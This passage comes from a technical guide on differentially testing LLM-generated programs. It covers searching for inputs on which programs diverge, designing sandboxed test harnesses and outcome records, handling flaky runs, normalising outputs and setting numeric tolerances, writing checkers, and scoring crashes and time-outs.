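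ProbeGen can also sort many candidate programs into clusters by behaviour. It starts with all of them in one cluster, picks two at random from the largest cluster and searches for a probe that separates them. It then runs that probe on every candidate and splits the clusters according to the results. It repeats this for up to ten pairs. Choosing a program from the largest cluster raised pass@1, the share of chosen programs that pass the benchmark's tests, from 40.6% to 44.6%. Pass@1 did not improve without the filter that discards irrelevant differences, or when random inputs replaced the model's probes.

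### Searching only where the tests cannot decide

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) has a model write several candidate programs and a set of tests, and treats both as unreliable. It runs every candidate on every test and records whether it passes. It then searches for an input on which two programs differ, but only among candidates with the same results on every test, because comparing every pair would take many model calls and the existing tests already separate most pairs that behave very differently.

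If two candidates pass and fail the same tests, the model receives both programs and the tests they pass, and writes an input generator aimed at cases where the programs might differ. Suppose `top_first` and `top_last` have passed every test so far. A suitable generator would draw scores from a small range, such as 1 to 3, so that ties are common. It might produce [2, 3, 3], on which `top_first` returns 1 and `top_last` returns 2.

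BACE turns such an input into two opposing tests, one expecting 1 and the other expecting 2. If the task has a single right answer, at least one of these tests is wrong. BACE initially keeps both and adjusts its confidence in each according to which candidates pass it, giving more weight to candidates it already rates as more likely to be correct. The few worked examples in the task description anchor these confidence estimates, because BACE treats them as correct.

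On 37 hard problems, the full method solved 49.6%, compared with 44.1% when the tests stayed fixed. The divergence search's share of this gain is unknown, because the full method also rewrites its ordinary tests and Silva and Perera did not test the search separately. The results varied by several percentage points between runs.

*Rule2DRC* (2026) describes a similar tool, SplitTester, for scripts that check chip designs against manufacturing rules. SplitTester groups the scripts by their outputs, whereas BACE uses only passes and failures, so it treats two different wrong answers as the same. SplitTester then picks a group that is both large and promising, shows the model three scripts from it and asks for tests that would separate them.

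### When the search finds nothing

A failed search shows that a particular method, with a particular budget, found no difference. How much this says about equivalence depends on how often the method succeeds when there is a difference to find. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the two programs differ, and s the method's success rate on pairs that do. After a failed search, the probability that they differ is

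q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

If q is one half and s is 81.7%, as for Mokav with GPT-3.5, a failed search lowers the probability that the programs differ from 50% to about 15%. If s is 9%, a failed search lowers that probability only to 48%, so it is very weak evidence that the programs are equivalent.

The value of s is hard to know because it depends on the programs. Mokav succeeded on 96% of the shortest tenth of its pairs and 72% of the longest tenth. Its overall success rate would also overestimate s for candidates that have already passed good tests, since any faults left in them are harder to find.

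The benchmark's unit tests serve as a second check for counting ProbeGen's misses. They rejected about 15% of the programs for which ProbeGen had reported no relevant difference, according to the paper's table, or 12.5% according to its text. In some of these cases, the search had found a difference but the filter had discarded it.

Sometimes the code itself gives another reason to believe that two programs do not differ. In DiffTestGen's larger dataset, none of the tools found a difference for 69 pull requests. Most of these pull requests made changes that should not affect the output, such as adding type annotations or refactoring.

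An agreement rate should not include inputs from a search. In the worked example above, the functions agreed on two inputs out of three, but only because the search failed twice before it succeeded. If the model had produced [4, 9, 9] after 30 failures, they would have appeared to agree 97% of the time. The generator aimed at ties has a similar effect. With three scores from 1 to 3, the functions agree on only 56% of the lists, compared with 99.85% when scores run from 1 to 1,000.

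Coverage-guided fuzzing, as in DIFUZZI, falls between estimating how often two programs agree and finding an input on which they differ. Dristi and Dwyer's similarity score is an agreement rate on inputs chosen for coverage, so it may differ from the rate users would see. A tester who wants both an agreement rate and a counterexample can report them separately. For the two scoring functions, these would be 99.85% agreement on random lists and the input [4, 9, 9].

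## Running the programs and recording what they do

Every program in a comparison has to run under the same conditions. Otherwise the tester may mistake a difference between two runs for a difference between two programs. The code that runs the programs is the test harness, and its steps are much the same for single functions and complete tools:

```
extract the program from the model's answer
build it; if that fails, save "did not build" and stop
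for each input in the shared input set:
    start a fresh container from a fixed image
    copy in the program and the input files
    run it with the input's arguments, standard input and environment,
        under fixed time and memory limits
    save the outcome record
    delete the container
```

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and an image is the template for creating one.

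Models often surround their code with explanations, so the code has to be extracted before it can be run. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) sampled 3,456 Python programs per experiment and used an extraction tool that keeps the requested function along with any helper functions and imports it may need. If such a tool missed an import, a correct function would fail with a `NameError`, and the failure would look like the model's mistake.

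The harness should record build results separately from run results. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had coding agents translate 21 software projects into other programming languages, and gave each agent the exact build and run commands that the harness would use later. One agent's translations all built but passed only 42% of the tests on average. One of these translations, a Python program, passed 0.5% of its tests because a single syntax error stopped the whole tool from loading. Its build still counted as a success, since Python may not report such an error until it loads the file.

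Isolation protects the machine from the generated code and keeps one run from affecting the next. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a container with 512 MB of memory, half a processor core, at most 64 processes and no network. Li and colleagues leave the network on so that builds can download packages. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a lighter setup that runs the code in a new Python process. The process does not inherit the harness's environment variables, which may contain access keys, and cannot import modules such as `os` and `socket`. Blocking imports can distort a comparison, because a program that uses `os` for something harmless will fail while an equivalent program without it succeeds. *ISOLATE(1)*, the manual for a programming-contest sandbox by Martin Mares and Bernard Blackham, instead describes letting a program open a network socket but giving it nothing outside the sandbox to connect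 to.

Each function call needs a fresh copy of the input. Otherwise, if the first function sorts the list in place, the second will receive the sorted list.

The time limit has to suit the programs and the machine. ExecuGraph's default is five seconds. *PROBE* (2026) sets a separate limit for each problem and language, at three times as long as the slowest reference solution takes on its longest test. Timing the reference solutions again on a slower machine raises the limit to match.

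### The outcome record

Each field of the outcome record can reveal something that the others miss:

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How the run ended | Whether the program finished, crashed, or ran until the harness stopped it |
| Exit code | An error that the program detected, even if it printed nothing |
| Signal | The type of crash, such as an illegal memory access |
| Standard output | Wrong, missing or reordered results, and how far a crashed program got |
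| Standard error | Warnings and error messages, often with the line that failed |
| Return value | A wrong result or a result of the wrong type, for functions |
| Files written | Results in the wrong place, damaged input files, forgotten temporary files |

A signal is a notice from the operating system that interrupts a program and often ends it.

Leaving out a field can lead to wrong verdicts. The success rule in *AgentForge* checks only that standard error is empty and that standard output contains neither "FAILED" nor "ERROR". It therefore fails a correct program that prints a harmless warning to standard error, and passes a program that silently stops with exit code 1.

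It is best to save the outputs exactly as the program produced them, so that the tester can later change the normalisation, or decide whether standard error should count, without rerunning the programs.

### Killed by the harness or crashed

A crash usually comes from a fault in the program, but the harness may kill a working program because a limit is set too low. A record that doesn't distinguish the two can make a slow program look broken.

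The exit code alone often cannot show whether a program timed out, failed to start or exited on its own. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a harness that stops programs after 180 seconds with the Linux command `timeout`. According to the GNU manual, this command returns 124 after a time-out, 125 if it fails itself, and 126 or 127 if it cannot start the program. Otherwise it normally passes on the program's own exit code, so a program that exits with 124 looks like a time-out. Python's standard library avoids this confusion by raising a `TimeoutExpired` error after killing the program.

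It is harder to recognise when a program has exceeded its memory limit. When the operating system kills a process for using too much memory, the harness typically receives exit code 137 or −9, but any other forced kill produces the same codes. NVIDIA's debugging guide for one sandbox recommends checking the container's count of memory kills to confirm the cause. If the whole sandbox dies, there is no exit code, and the harness has to query the container manager to find out what happened.

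Reaching a resource limit can also look like a bug. When a program in the contest sandbox reaches its address-space limit, the sandbox lets it continue, but its next request for memory fails, and it may then stop with its own error message. A program that exceeds its stack limit receives the signal SIGSEGV, the usual sign of an illegal memory access. If a failure disappears when the program is rerun with higher limits, the limit probably caused it. The sandbox reports its own internal errors under a separate status code, XX, so that they do not count against the program.

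Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how often such failures occurred when coding agents worked through the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks when containers were killed as soon as they exceeded the recommended resources, 2.1% when the limit was three times higher, and 0.5% with no cap. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway, so the success rate hardly changed between the first two settings. Rates for single programs will differ, since agents also install packages and run test suites. Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed memory separately from the limit at which it is killed, so that a short peak does not end a run.

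Python functions can also crash the harness. The harness can easily catch an ordinary Python error, but a crash in compiled library code ends the whole process. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes running each check in a new process with a 30-second limit. A crash then ends only that check, and the harness records it as a separate type of failure.

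Readers cannot separate kinds of failure that a study has merged. In their refactoring study, Dristi and Dwyer give only a combined total for time-outs and compilation errors, although a rewrite that does not compile is almost certainly broken and one that timed out may only be slow.

### Return values and their types

Command-line tools produce text, which is easy to save. A function can return any object, so the harness has to serialise it, which means turning it into text. Shypula and colleagues did this to measure how varied models' programs are. Their 108 tasks describe the input but leave open what to compute from it. A wrapper script calls the function on every test input and writes each result as a string that includes its type and, recursively, the types of everything inside it. Two programs count as equivalent if their strings match on all inputs. A simplified version for a few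 common types looks like this:

```python
def serialise(v):
    name = type(v).__name__
    if isinstance(v, (list, tuple, set)):
        parts = [serialise(x) for x in v]
        if isinstance(v, set):
            parts.sort()
        return f"{name}({', '.join(parts)})"
    return f"{name}:{v!r}"
```

For `[3, (4, 5.0)]` it returns `list(int:3, tuple(int:4, float:5.0))`. Python's equality test treats the integer 3 and the float 3.0 as equal, and therefore also `[3]` and `[3.0]`, but the strings for each pair differ. The strings also differ for the list `[1, 2]` and the tuple `(1, 2)`, which Python already treats as unequal.

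A difference in type can be an early sign of a difference in value. If two functions halve an even number n, one with `n // 2` and the other with `n / 2`, they return 3 and 3.0 for 6. Code that uses the result as a list index works with 3 but fails with 3.0. For some very large n the values differ too, because of the same rounding that made `int(n / k)` differ from `n // k` in one of Mokav's pairs. Comparing types distinguishes the two functions on the first input, so the tester doesn't need to find such a large number.

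The same strictness produces false alarms when the task doesn't specify the return type. If a function has to return two positions, a list and a tuple may work equally well. Many of the programs that Shypula and colleagues compared had no required return type, so two that did the same calculation could count as different. This may have raised their measure of variety somewhat. A tester can save the types and ignore the irrelevant ones during the comparison, but cannot recover types that the harness never saved.

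Serialisation can also create differences. By default, Python's text for an object of a user-defined class includes the object's memory address, which usually changes from run to run. Such objects need a rule that writes out their contents instead. Sets have no fixed order, so the code above sorts their parts.

### When a program disagrees with itself

Some programs give different results on the same input. This function returns the distinct words in a text:

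```python
def distinct(text):
    return list(set(text.split()))
```

Each time Python starts, it normally picks a random number that affects how it orders strings in a set. If a function collects the words of a text in a set, their order can therefore change from one process to the next, although it stays the same when the function runs twice on the same text in one process. A harness that repeats the call without restarting Python will miss this variation.

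The machine's settings can affect results too. For programs that print the date or time, the harness can set the clock to the same time for every run. Sort order can depend on the locale, the setting for language and region. Some locales put all capital letters first, so "Banana" comes before "apple", while others put "apple" first. Yang and colleagues use standard container images to remove differences in time format and locale.

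The harness can only partly control random numbers. It can fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, so that a program behaves the same way each time it runs. But two programs that use their random numbers in a different order can still produce different results from the same seed.

Programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time) may print their lines in whatever order the threads finish. They may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the last digit of the sum. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

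*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) examined 115 unstable database tests written by two language models. Of these, 71 depended on query results coming in a certain order, but the queries did not specify one. Another 12 were tests whose first run affects the outcome of the second, for example by leaving data behind.

Data left over from earlier runs needs a different remedy from randomness. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that statistics can handle random outcomes if the runs are independent and the probabilities stay the same. Leftover state breaks this condition, so the paper suggests starting every run from the same state, as a fresh container does. However, a fresh start can hide bugs. For example, a Python function that begins `def add_tag(tag, tags=[])` and appends to `tags` keeps the same list between calls. Called with "a" and then "b", it returns `["a"]`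 and then `["a", "b"]`. If every call runs in a new process, the second call returns `["b"]` and the bug goes undetected.

Machine load affects results mainly through time limits. The contest sandbox's manual recommends limiting processor time, which does not include time the operating system gives to other tasks. It also recommends a much higher limit on elapsed time to catch programs that are sleeping.

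Running each program several times and comparing its records across runs catches much of the remaining variation. These repeats should use new processes and, where possible, different random seeds. If the reference program's records vary on an input, a single mismatch with a candidate on that input is weak evidence of a real difference. Yang and colleagues discard tests that the original program does not pass every time, and Hu and colleagues count differences only after removing unstable tests. A few repeats can miss rare variation. If a program gives an unusual output in one run out of ten, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and 20 runs 12% of the time.

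Discarding every input on which any program is unstable may remove all the inputs that use a program's parallel mode, for example, and the final score then does not cover that mode. It may also discard evidence of a fault that the tester is looking for, such as two threads in a candidate overwriting each other's results. When there is a reference, it is safer to drop an input only if the reference is unstable, and to record a candidate's instability as a finding.

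Normalising outputs can make some unstable cases usable. *PerfArena* (2026) describes a benchmark that ignores the order of output lines when the lines are independent and each has its own label. Sorting the results of `distinct` would also work if the task allows any order. If the task asks for the words in order of first appearance, sorting would hide a real bug. Fixing Python's random seed might hide it too, because the function could happen to return the right order on every run.

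### What the record leaves out

Most harnesses do not compare speed, memory use, network traffic or changes to global state, meaning data that other parts of a program share. DIFUZZI, for example, checks only return values or standard output, and Dristi and Dwyer leave changes to global state and written files to future work. These two functions show what such a comparison can miss:

```python
def smallest(xs):
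    return min(xs)

def smallest_sorting(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs[0]
```

Two functions can return the same values but have different side effects. For example, one function might find the smallest item in a list without changing the list, while another, `smallest_sorting`, sorts the caller's list in place and returns the first item. They return the same value for every non-empty list of integers, so comparing return values gives them a similarity score of 1. But `smallest_sorting` can break any code that relies on the list's original order. A harness could detect the reordering by saving the arguments after the call as well as before it.

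Speed and memory use need to be measured separately from equivalence. The harness in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* uses one tool to time each correct program and another to sample its memory use every millisecond. Half of the rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's refactoring study were meant to make a program faster, but the study's equivalence check could not show whether any did.

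Isolation can hide a difference between programs. Suppose one of two otherwise identical programs tries to send its input to an outside server and ignores any error. With the network off, the attempt fails, and both programs produce the same exit code, output and files. The harness would have to log attempted connections to tell them apart.

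## Deciding whether two outputs count as the same

Programs that do the same job often produce slightly different outcome records. One may leave out the newline at the end of its output, or print 0.6 where another prints 0.6000000000000001. The tester needs rules that ignore such differences but still catch the ones that matter. The main options, roughly from strict to loose, are:

| Comparison | False difference it removes | Real difference it can hide |
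|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | None | Anything the harness did not save, such as a changed file |
| Trimmed white space | A missing newline at the end of the output | Two spaces at the end of a line of Markdown, which create a line break |
| Case folding | "Yes" and "YES" | `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt`, which are different files on Linux |
| Parsed structures | `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` and `{"b": 2, "a": 1}` | `{"a": 1, "a": 2}` and `{"a": 2}`, which Python's JSON parser reads as the same |
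| Sorted collections | [3, 4] and [4, 3], if the task allows any order | Search results with the best match last instead of first |
| Numeric tolerance | 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001 | A probability of 0 instead of 0.0000025 |
| Task-specific checker | Two equally short routes | A longer route, if the checker tests only that the route reaches its destination |

Comparing bytes can work even across programming languages. In *WFDB-x*, Sameni (2026) used AI models to translate a C package for heart recordings and other medical signals into seven languages. The tests compare each version's output, error messages, exit codes and written files byte for byte, nearly always against those of the C programs. All seven versions passed all 1,098 cases, but every version except the C++ one needed extra code to reproduce details of C, such as how it prints decimals and what happens when an integer grows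 too large.

Sameni made an exception for FLAC files, a compression format best known for audio. Two correct encoders can produce different FLAC files from the same data, so the tests decode both files and compare the contents, much like parsing JSON before comparing it. This comparison would not detect an encoder that hardly compressed the data.

Small details of the comparison rule can change whether two outputs match. The lists [3, 3, 4] and [3, 4] still differ after sorting, but they match if the harness converts them to sets, which drop repeats. He and colleagues convert line endings to one form, strip white space at the end of outputs and turn return values into text. Using text makes the number 3 match the text "3", whereas type-aware serialisation would keep them distinct.

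*PerfArena*, a benchmark from November 2026, compares programs in seven languages with C++ references, using different rules for different kinds of output. For text such as DNA sequences, it ignores white space and case. That suits its tasks, but a tool that marks repetitive stretches of a genome in lower case would need a rule that checks case. For two numerical programs, the benchmark allows an absolute difference of 1e-6. For a program that draws a fractal as a bitmap, it allows up to 16 bytes to differ because languages round slightly differently at the fractal's edge. If each byte holds eight black-and-white pixels, errors in as many as 128 pixels could pass. For problems from the coding site LeetCode, the benchmark has a validator that accepts legitimate reorderings, although its published results for these problems come from LeetCode's own judge.

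*HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs differently depending on their type. It asks models to speed up parts of scientific programs and compares each new version's output with the original's. Numbers must agree within a tolerance, text must match exactly, and images and other binary outputs go through a binary comparison. A program could therefore fail because rounding changed a single pixel, while it would pass under *PerfArena*'s 16-byte allowance.

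### Numeric tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed limit on the difference between two numbers. A relative tolerance makes the limit proportional to their size. The `allclose` function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, combines the two. It accepts an output a for a reference value b if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|,

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. *NSan* (2021), which describes a tool for finding numerical errors, calls similarity between two such numbers "a surprisingly ill-defined problem".

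An absolute tolerance only suits numbers of a certain size. Near ten billion, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so a tolerance of 0.000001 accepts only identical values. For very small numbers, the same tolerance may accept any other very small number. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two generated programs that passed a test this way without doing the computation. They were supposed to compute a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Each list had 393,216 numbers, so the correct probabilities averaged about 0.0000025. The tolerance was 0.01, so a list of zeros would have passed.

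Sometimes no fixed tolerance works well. *MKEvolve* (2026) tried several on an attention block, a part of a language model that chains several calculations together. A tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, and 0.01 missed two of five bugs. The paper instead checks each intermediate result separately. It runs a correct version 20 times to measure the normal error at each step, then sets that step's tolerance slightly above the largest error seen. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that benchmarks for programs on graphics chips typically set tolerances 10 to 1,000 times larger than the measured error, so real faults can pass.

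A tolerance that is too strict also distorts results. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares the scores of generated programs at tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. The stricter setting mainly excludes problems with long sums, because correct programs that add the numbers in a different order can differ by nearly 0.0001. The average speed-up, calculated on the remaining problems, is then too high.

Even a sensible tolerance can miss a small error that grows. One task in *PerfArena* simulates the orbits of planets. Two programs by the same model started Jupiter in the wrong place, which changed the system's initial energy by 7e-8, well below the tolerance of 1e-6. Both passed the correctness test, which used a short simulation. After 15 million steps, the error in the energy had reached 1.4e-6. *PerfArena* found the fault by running all 735 accepted programs at full size and comparing the outputs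 again; the other 733 matched.

Another approach is to remove the cause of the rounding differences. *MLIRBench* (2026) compares each program with an altered version of it, both in a format that compilers use internally. It switches off the compiler optimisations that reorder arithmetic, builds both programs with the same settings and requires identical results. Any remaining difference comes from the alteration. This would not help with two candidates whose code adds the same numbers in different orders.

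### Why tolerance breaks clusters

Tolerance causes a further problem when a tester wants to group several programs by behaviour. Suppose three candidates print these numbers and the tolerance is 1e-6:

- A prints 1.0000000
- B prints 1.0000008
- C prints 1.0000016

When outputs match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, candidate A's output can match B's and B's can match C's, while A's and C's differ by 0.0000016 and do not match. Because closeness is not transitive, these candidates don't divide naturally into clusters. If a harness compares each new candidate with the first member of an existing cluster, the clusters depend on the order of the candidates. Starting with A groups A with B and leaves C alone, starting with C groups C with B and leaves A alone, and starting with B groups all three. A vote for the largest cluster could therefore return a different program if the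 candidates were reordered.

The `allclose` formula is asymmetric because it scales the relative tolerance only by b, the reference value. With a relative tolerance of 10% and no absolute tolerance, 100 matches a reference of 110.5, but 110.5 does not match a reference of 100. When neither program is the reference, the result can therefore depend on which program's output is used as b.

Rounding every number before the comparison restores transitivity, since the harness then checks whether the rounded numbers are equal. But it separates close numbers that lie on either side of a rounding boundary. At six decimals, 1.00000049 rounds to 1.000000 and 1.00000051 rounds to 1.000001, although they differ by only 0.00000002. Meanwhile, 1.00000051 and 1.00000149 both round to 1.000001, although they are 49 times as far apart.

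Long outputs often contain nearly equal numbers that round to different values. If two programs' results typically differ by 0.00000001, about 1% of pairs will differ after rounding to six decimals. With 1,000 numbers in the output, at least one pair will almost certainly fail to match. *Clone and graft* (2015), on testing scientific software, describes developers who tried to avoid rounding noise by printing only a few digits. They eventually switched to `numdiff`, which finds the numbers in two text files and compares them within a tolerance.

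With a reference program, the tester can compare each candidate with the reference and does not need transitivity. Two candidates that match the reference may still differ from each other by up to twice an absolute tolerance. Without a reference, the tester can cluster the candidates by distance. He et al. measure the distance between two candidates as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. They start with each candidate in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them until two clusters remain. They compare normalised outputs exactly, but the same procedure would work with a tolerance. Unlike candidates in the same behaviour cluster, candidates in one of these clusters can disagree on some inputs.

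### Standard error

Standard error is harder to compare than standard output because much of it depends on how a program works and where it runs. A Python program that fails might print this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/tmp/run-17/tool.py", line 42, in load
    return table[key]
KeyError: 'mass'
```

Only the last line of a traceback describes the error. The file path depends on the harness, while the line number, function name and quoted code depend on how someone wrote the program. Two independently written programs will rarely agree on any of these details, even when they fail for the same reason.

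Successful runs can also print messages that vary between executions. One version of a library may print a warning that a function will soon be removed, while another may not. Some messages contain memory addresses or timings, such as "finished in 0.31 s", which change from run to run. A progress message printed once a second may never appear on a fast machine.

A tester can deal with this noise in four ways: ignore standard error, check only whether it is empty, compare the type of error, or compare the text after scrubbing it. Scrubbing means removing or replacing the parts that vary for irrelevant reasons. In this comparison of the four rules, the programs have the same exit code and standard output, and scrubbing removes paths, addresses and timings and cuts each traceback to its last line:

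| What differs in standard error | Ignore it | Empty or not | Error type | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one program prints a harmless warning | Match | Differ | Match | Differ |
| The same error occurs at different lines of code | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| One reports a missing file, the other a lack of permission | Match | Match | Differ | Differ |
| Both report a format error, but name different lines of the input file | Match | Match | Match | Differ |

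The emptiness check is the least useful of the four. It flags harmless warnings as differences and fails to distinguish unrelated errors. Comparing error types works well for functions in one language, but command-line tools often print error messages that don't include a type. To compare programs across languages, the tester also needs a table of corresponding error types.

Scrubbed text catches the most, but the result depends on the patterns. These remove paths and line numbers from Python tracebacks:

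```python
import re

def scrub(text):
    text = re.sub(r'File ".*/', 'File "', text)
    return re.sub(r'line \d+', 'line N', text)
```

The second pattern also changes "missing value on line 12 of data.csv" to "missing value on line N of data.csv". If one program counts lines from 0 and the other from 1, they report different line numbers for the same missing value, and scrubbing hides the mistake. A safer pattern would change line numbers only inside tracebacks.

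The tester can list what to compare instead of removing noise. *OVAL* describes a tool from 2003 for testing particle-physics software. By default it compares only lines that start with "OVAL:", and testers can add patterns for other relevant lines. This prevents false alarms from unexpected noise, but the comparison also misses unexpected error messages.

He et al. compare exit codes first, then standard output. They usually ignore standard error if both programs succeeded, but include it if both failed, to distinguish between kinds of failure. Their listed normalisation steps do not remove paths or line numbers, so two programs that fail with the same Python error at different lines would still count as different.

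Error text is part of the required behaviour if the task specifies it or if users or other programs rely on it. A compiler that reports an error on the wrong line is faulty even if it rejects the right programs, and a replacement program may have to work with scripts that search the old program's messages. Sameni required the rewritten medical tools to print the same messages as the C tools for this kind of compatibility. Standard error can matter even when the exit code is zero. When the disk was full, the original C tools reported that they could not write their output but still exited with 0, so a harness that ignored standard error after a zero exit code would have missed the warning.

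If nobody has specified the messages, it is usually enough to compare whether each program failed and, where possible, the type of error.

### Tasks with several correct answers

Some tasks have several right answers that normalisation can't make identical without also making wrong answers match. Suppose a program must order numbered jobs so that job 0 and job 1 both come before job 2. Both [0, 1, 2] and [1, 0, 2] are right, so a mismatch between two programs is not evidence that either has a bug. Sorting the outputs would make these two match, but it would also make them match the wrong answer [2, 0, 1]. The tester can't always list the right answers either. *CodeContests+* points out that n jobs can have up to n! valid orders, which is already millions for ten jobs.

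A checker program solves this by testing each answer against the task:

```python
def valid_order(n, rules, order):
    place = {job: i for i, job in enumerate(order)}
    return (sorted(order) == list(range(n))
            and all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in rules))
```

A valid order must include every job exactly once and respect every rule. The tester runs a checker for these two conditions on each program's output instead of comparing the outputs with each other. This tests whether both programs are correct rather than whether they behave the same. Somebody also has to write an oracle for the task, which is some of the work that differential testing was meant to avoid, although checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

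Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBox*, used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that exact matching of outputs was unsuitable for 14.6% of them. About four-fifths of these allowed several answers, and the rest needed a numeric tolerance. Exact matching rejected 59% of the known correct solutions to these problems. They also trained a model on 1,200 of the problems where exact matching rejected correct solutions. It scored 27% on a coding benchmark when the rewards came from exact matching and 33% when they came from checkers.

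Language models can write the checkers, but those checkers need testing. Zheng and colleagues compared model-written checkers with human-written ones on 27 hard problems. Depending on the model, the model-written checkers accepted 90% to 96% of correct programs, but also 11% to 16% of wrong ones.

A checker can be too permissive or too strict. Without its first condition, `valid_order` would accept [0, 1, 2, 2], which lists job 2 twice. A checker that accepted only the reference's answer would reject other valid orders. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses a model to look for both faults by constructing a wrong output that the checker accepts or a right one that it rejects. *AutoCode* (2025) has a model write three checkers and 40 test cases, each with an output and its expected verdict, and keeps the checker that does best on them. Because the same model writes the checkers and the expected verdicts,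 one misreading of the problem can affect both, as with model-written validators.

The alternative is to leave out tasks with more than one correct output, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does. This avoids false alarms, but the results then apply only to tasks with a single correct output.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Testers should choose the comparison rules before they see how the candidates score. Otherwise they may loosen the rules until the results look reasonable, or examine one model's failures more carefully than another's. Programming contests already set their rules in advance. ICPC's *2024 JudgingNotes* (2024) told contestants at a major university contest that the judges would accept an extra blank at the end of a line but not a gigabyte of blanks. Each problem with decimal output would state its tolerance, and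 a misspelt "impossible" would count as a wrong answer.

The tester can try out the rules on programs outside the comparison. Repeated runs of the reference should match each other, a correct program written in a different way should match the reference, and deliberately broken versions should not. If a broken version passes, either the rules are too loose or the inputs do not reveal the fault, and the tester can tell which from the saved outputs.

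Testers will still find some false differences later. *PerfArena* reviewed rejected programs and widened its rules when the comparison was at fault. Testers should also check a sample of accepted programs, since a review of rejected ones can't find those that were wrongly accepted. In *PerfArena*, a separate check of unusually fast programs found four that calculated the expected output with a formula instead of building tree structures in memory, as they were supposed to. Their output was correct, so a stricter comparison of outputs would not have caught them. After any change to the rules, the tester should reapply them to the saved outputs of every program, including those that had already passed.

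Reporting scores with and without normalisation shows how much the comparison rules affect the result. Suppose a candidate matches the reference on 62% of inputs byte for byte, on 94% after trimming white space and on 95% with a numeric tolerance as well. Most of the mismatches came only from white space, and the tolerance hardly affected the score. If the tolerance had raised the score from 62% to 95%, readers would need to know how the tester chose it.

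## Crashes, time-outs and inputs on which programs fail

A failed run may not produce an output to compare, so the tester needs a failure rule for counting crashes, time-outs and other failed runs. Testers who use different failure rules can report very different scores from the same recorded outcomes.

The fault may lie with the program, the input or the test set-up:

| What happens | What it suggests | How to check |
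|---|---|---|
| The program does not build | Broken code, or a missing library | Build a program that is known to work with the same commands |
| It crashes on every input | A basic mistake, or a harness that passes inputs in the wrong form | See whether other programs run on these inputs |
| It crashes on some inputs | A special case that the code does not handle, or invalid inputs | Compare these inputs with the task description |
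| It stops with its own error message | An invalid input, or a program that is stricter than the task | Look for the rule behind the message in the task description |
| It times out | An endless loop, a slow method or a tight limit | Rerun it with a much longer limit |
| The harness fails | Nothing about the program | Repair the harness and rerun |
| Every program fails on the same input | An invalid input or a faulty set-up, or sometimes a mistake that all the programs share | Read the input and run a trusted solution on it |

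Harness failures are common enough to affect results. The tool built by He and colleagues has a language model write the code that turns a fuzzer's bytes into function arguments. This code failed to compile or run for 3.4% to 8.1% of tasks, depending on the experiment. The tool then returned the candidate it had picked for fuzzing, without comparing it with the others. Allamanis and Yin's search tool, ProbeGen, could not run 11% of the programs. Some tasks asked for a class, which ProbeGen cannot test, and for others the model failed to write arguments of the required types.

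If every program fails on an input, the tester should first suspect the input or the harness. Shypula and colleagues found and corrected several faulty functions that turned their test inputs into arguments, a kind of fault that can make correct programs crash. Experienced problem setters make mistakes too. *CodeContests+* mentions an incorrect test case in a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals, a major programming contest. But sometimes all the programs are wrong, for example when candidates from one model all overlook the same special case.

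### Four ways to count a failure

Suppose the task is to read numbers from standard input and print their mean. Here is program A:

```python
import sys
xs = [float(x) for x in sys.stdin.read().split()]
print(sum(xs) / len(xs))
```

Program B is the same, except that it prints 0.0 if there are no numbers. C reads whole numbers and rounds the mean down. D is a copy of A with `len(x)` instead of `len(xs)` in the last line, so it always fails. On five inputs, the programs do this:

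| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2 4` | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 | fails |
| `1 2` | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | fails |
| (empty) | fails | 0.0 | fails | fails |
| `7` | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | fails |
| `a` | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The comparison is numeric, so 3.0 matches 3. For any two programs, each input belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer (s) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
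| Different answers (d) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only one program fails (o) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both programs fail (b) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Four simple failure rules turn these counts into scores:

| Failure rule | Formula | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a joint failure as a match | (s + b) / (s + d + o + b) | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Drop joint failures | s / (s + d + o) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
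| Drop an input if either program fails | s / (s + d) | 3/3 | 2/3 | undefined |
| Never count a failure as a match | s / (s + d + o + b) | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |

If two programs count as matching when both fail, the score measures how often they have the same outcome. This is suitable for testing a rewrite that should fail wherever its original fails. But it also gives D 40% agreement with A, even though D never prints a mean.

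If inputs on which both programs fail are dropped, the score measures how often the programs agree when at least one gives an answer. D then scores zero. B still loses a point for the empty input, because it prints an answer where A fails.

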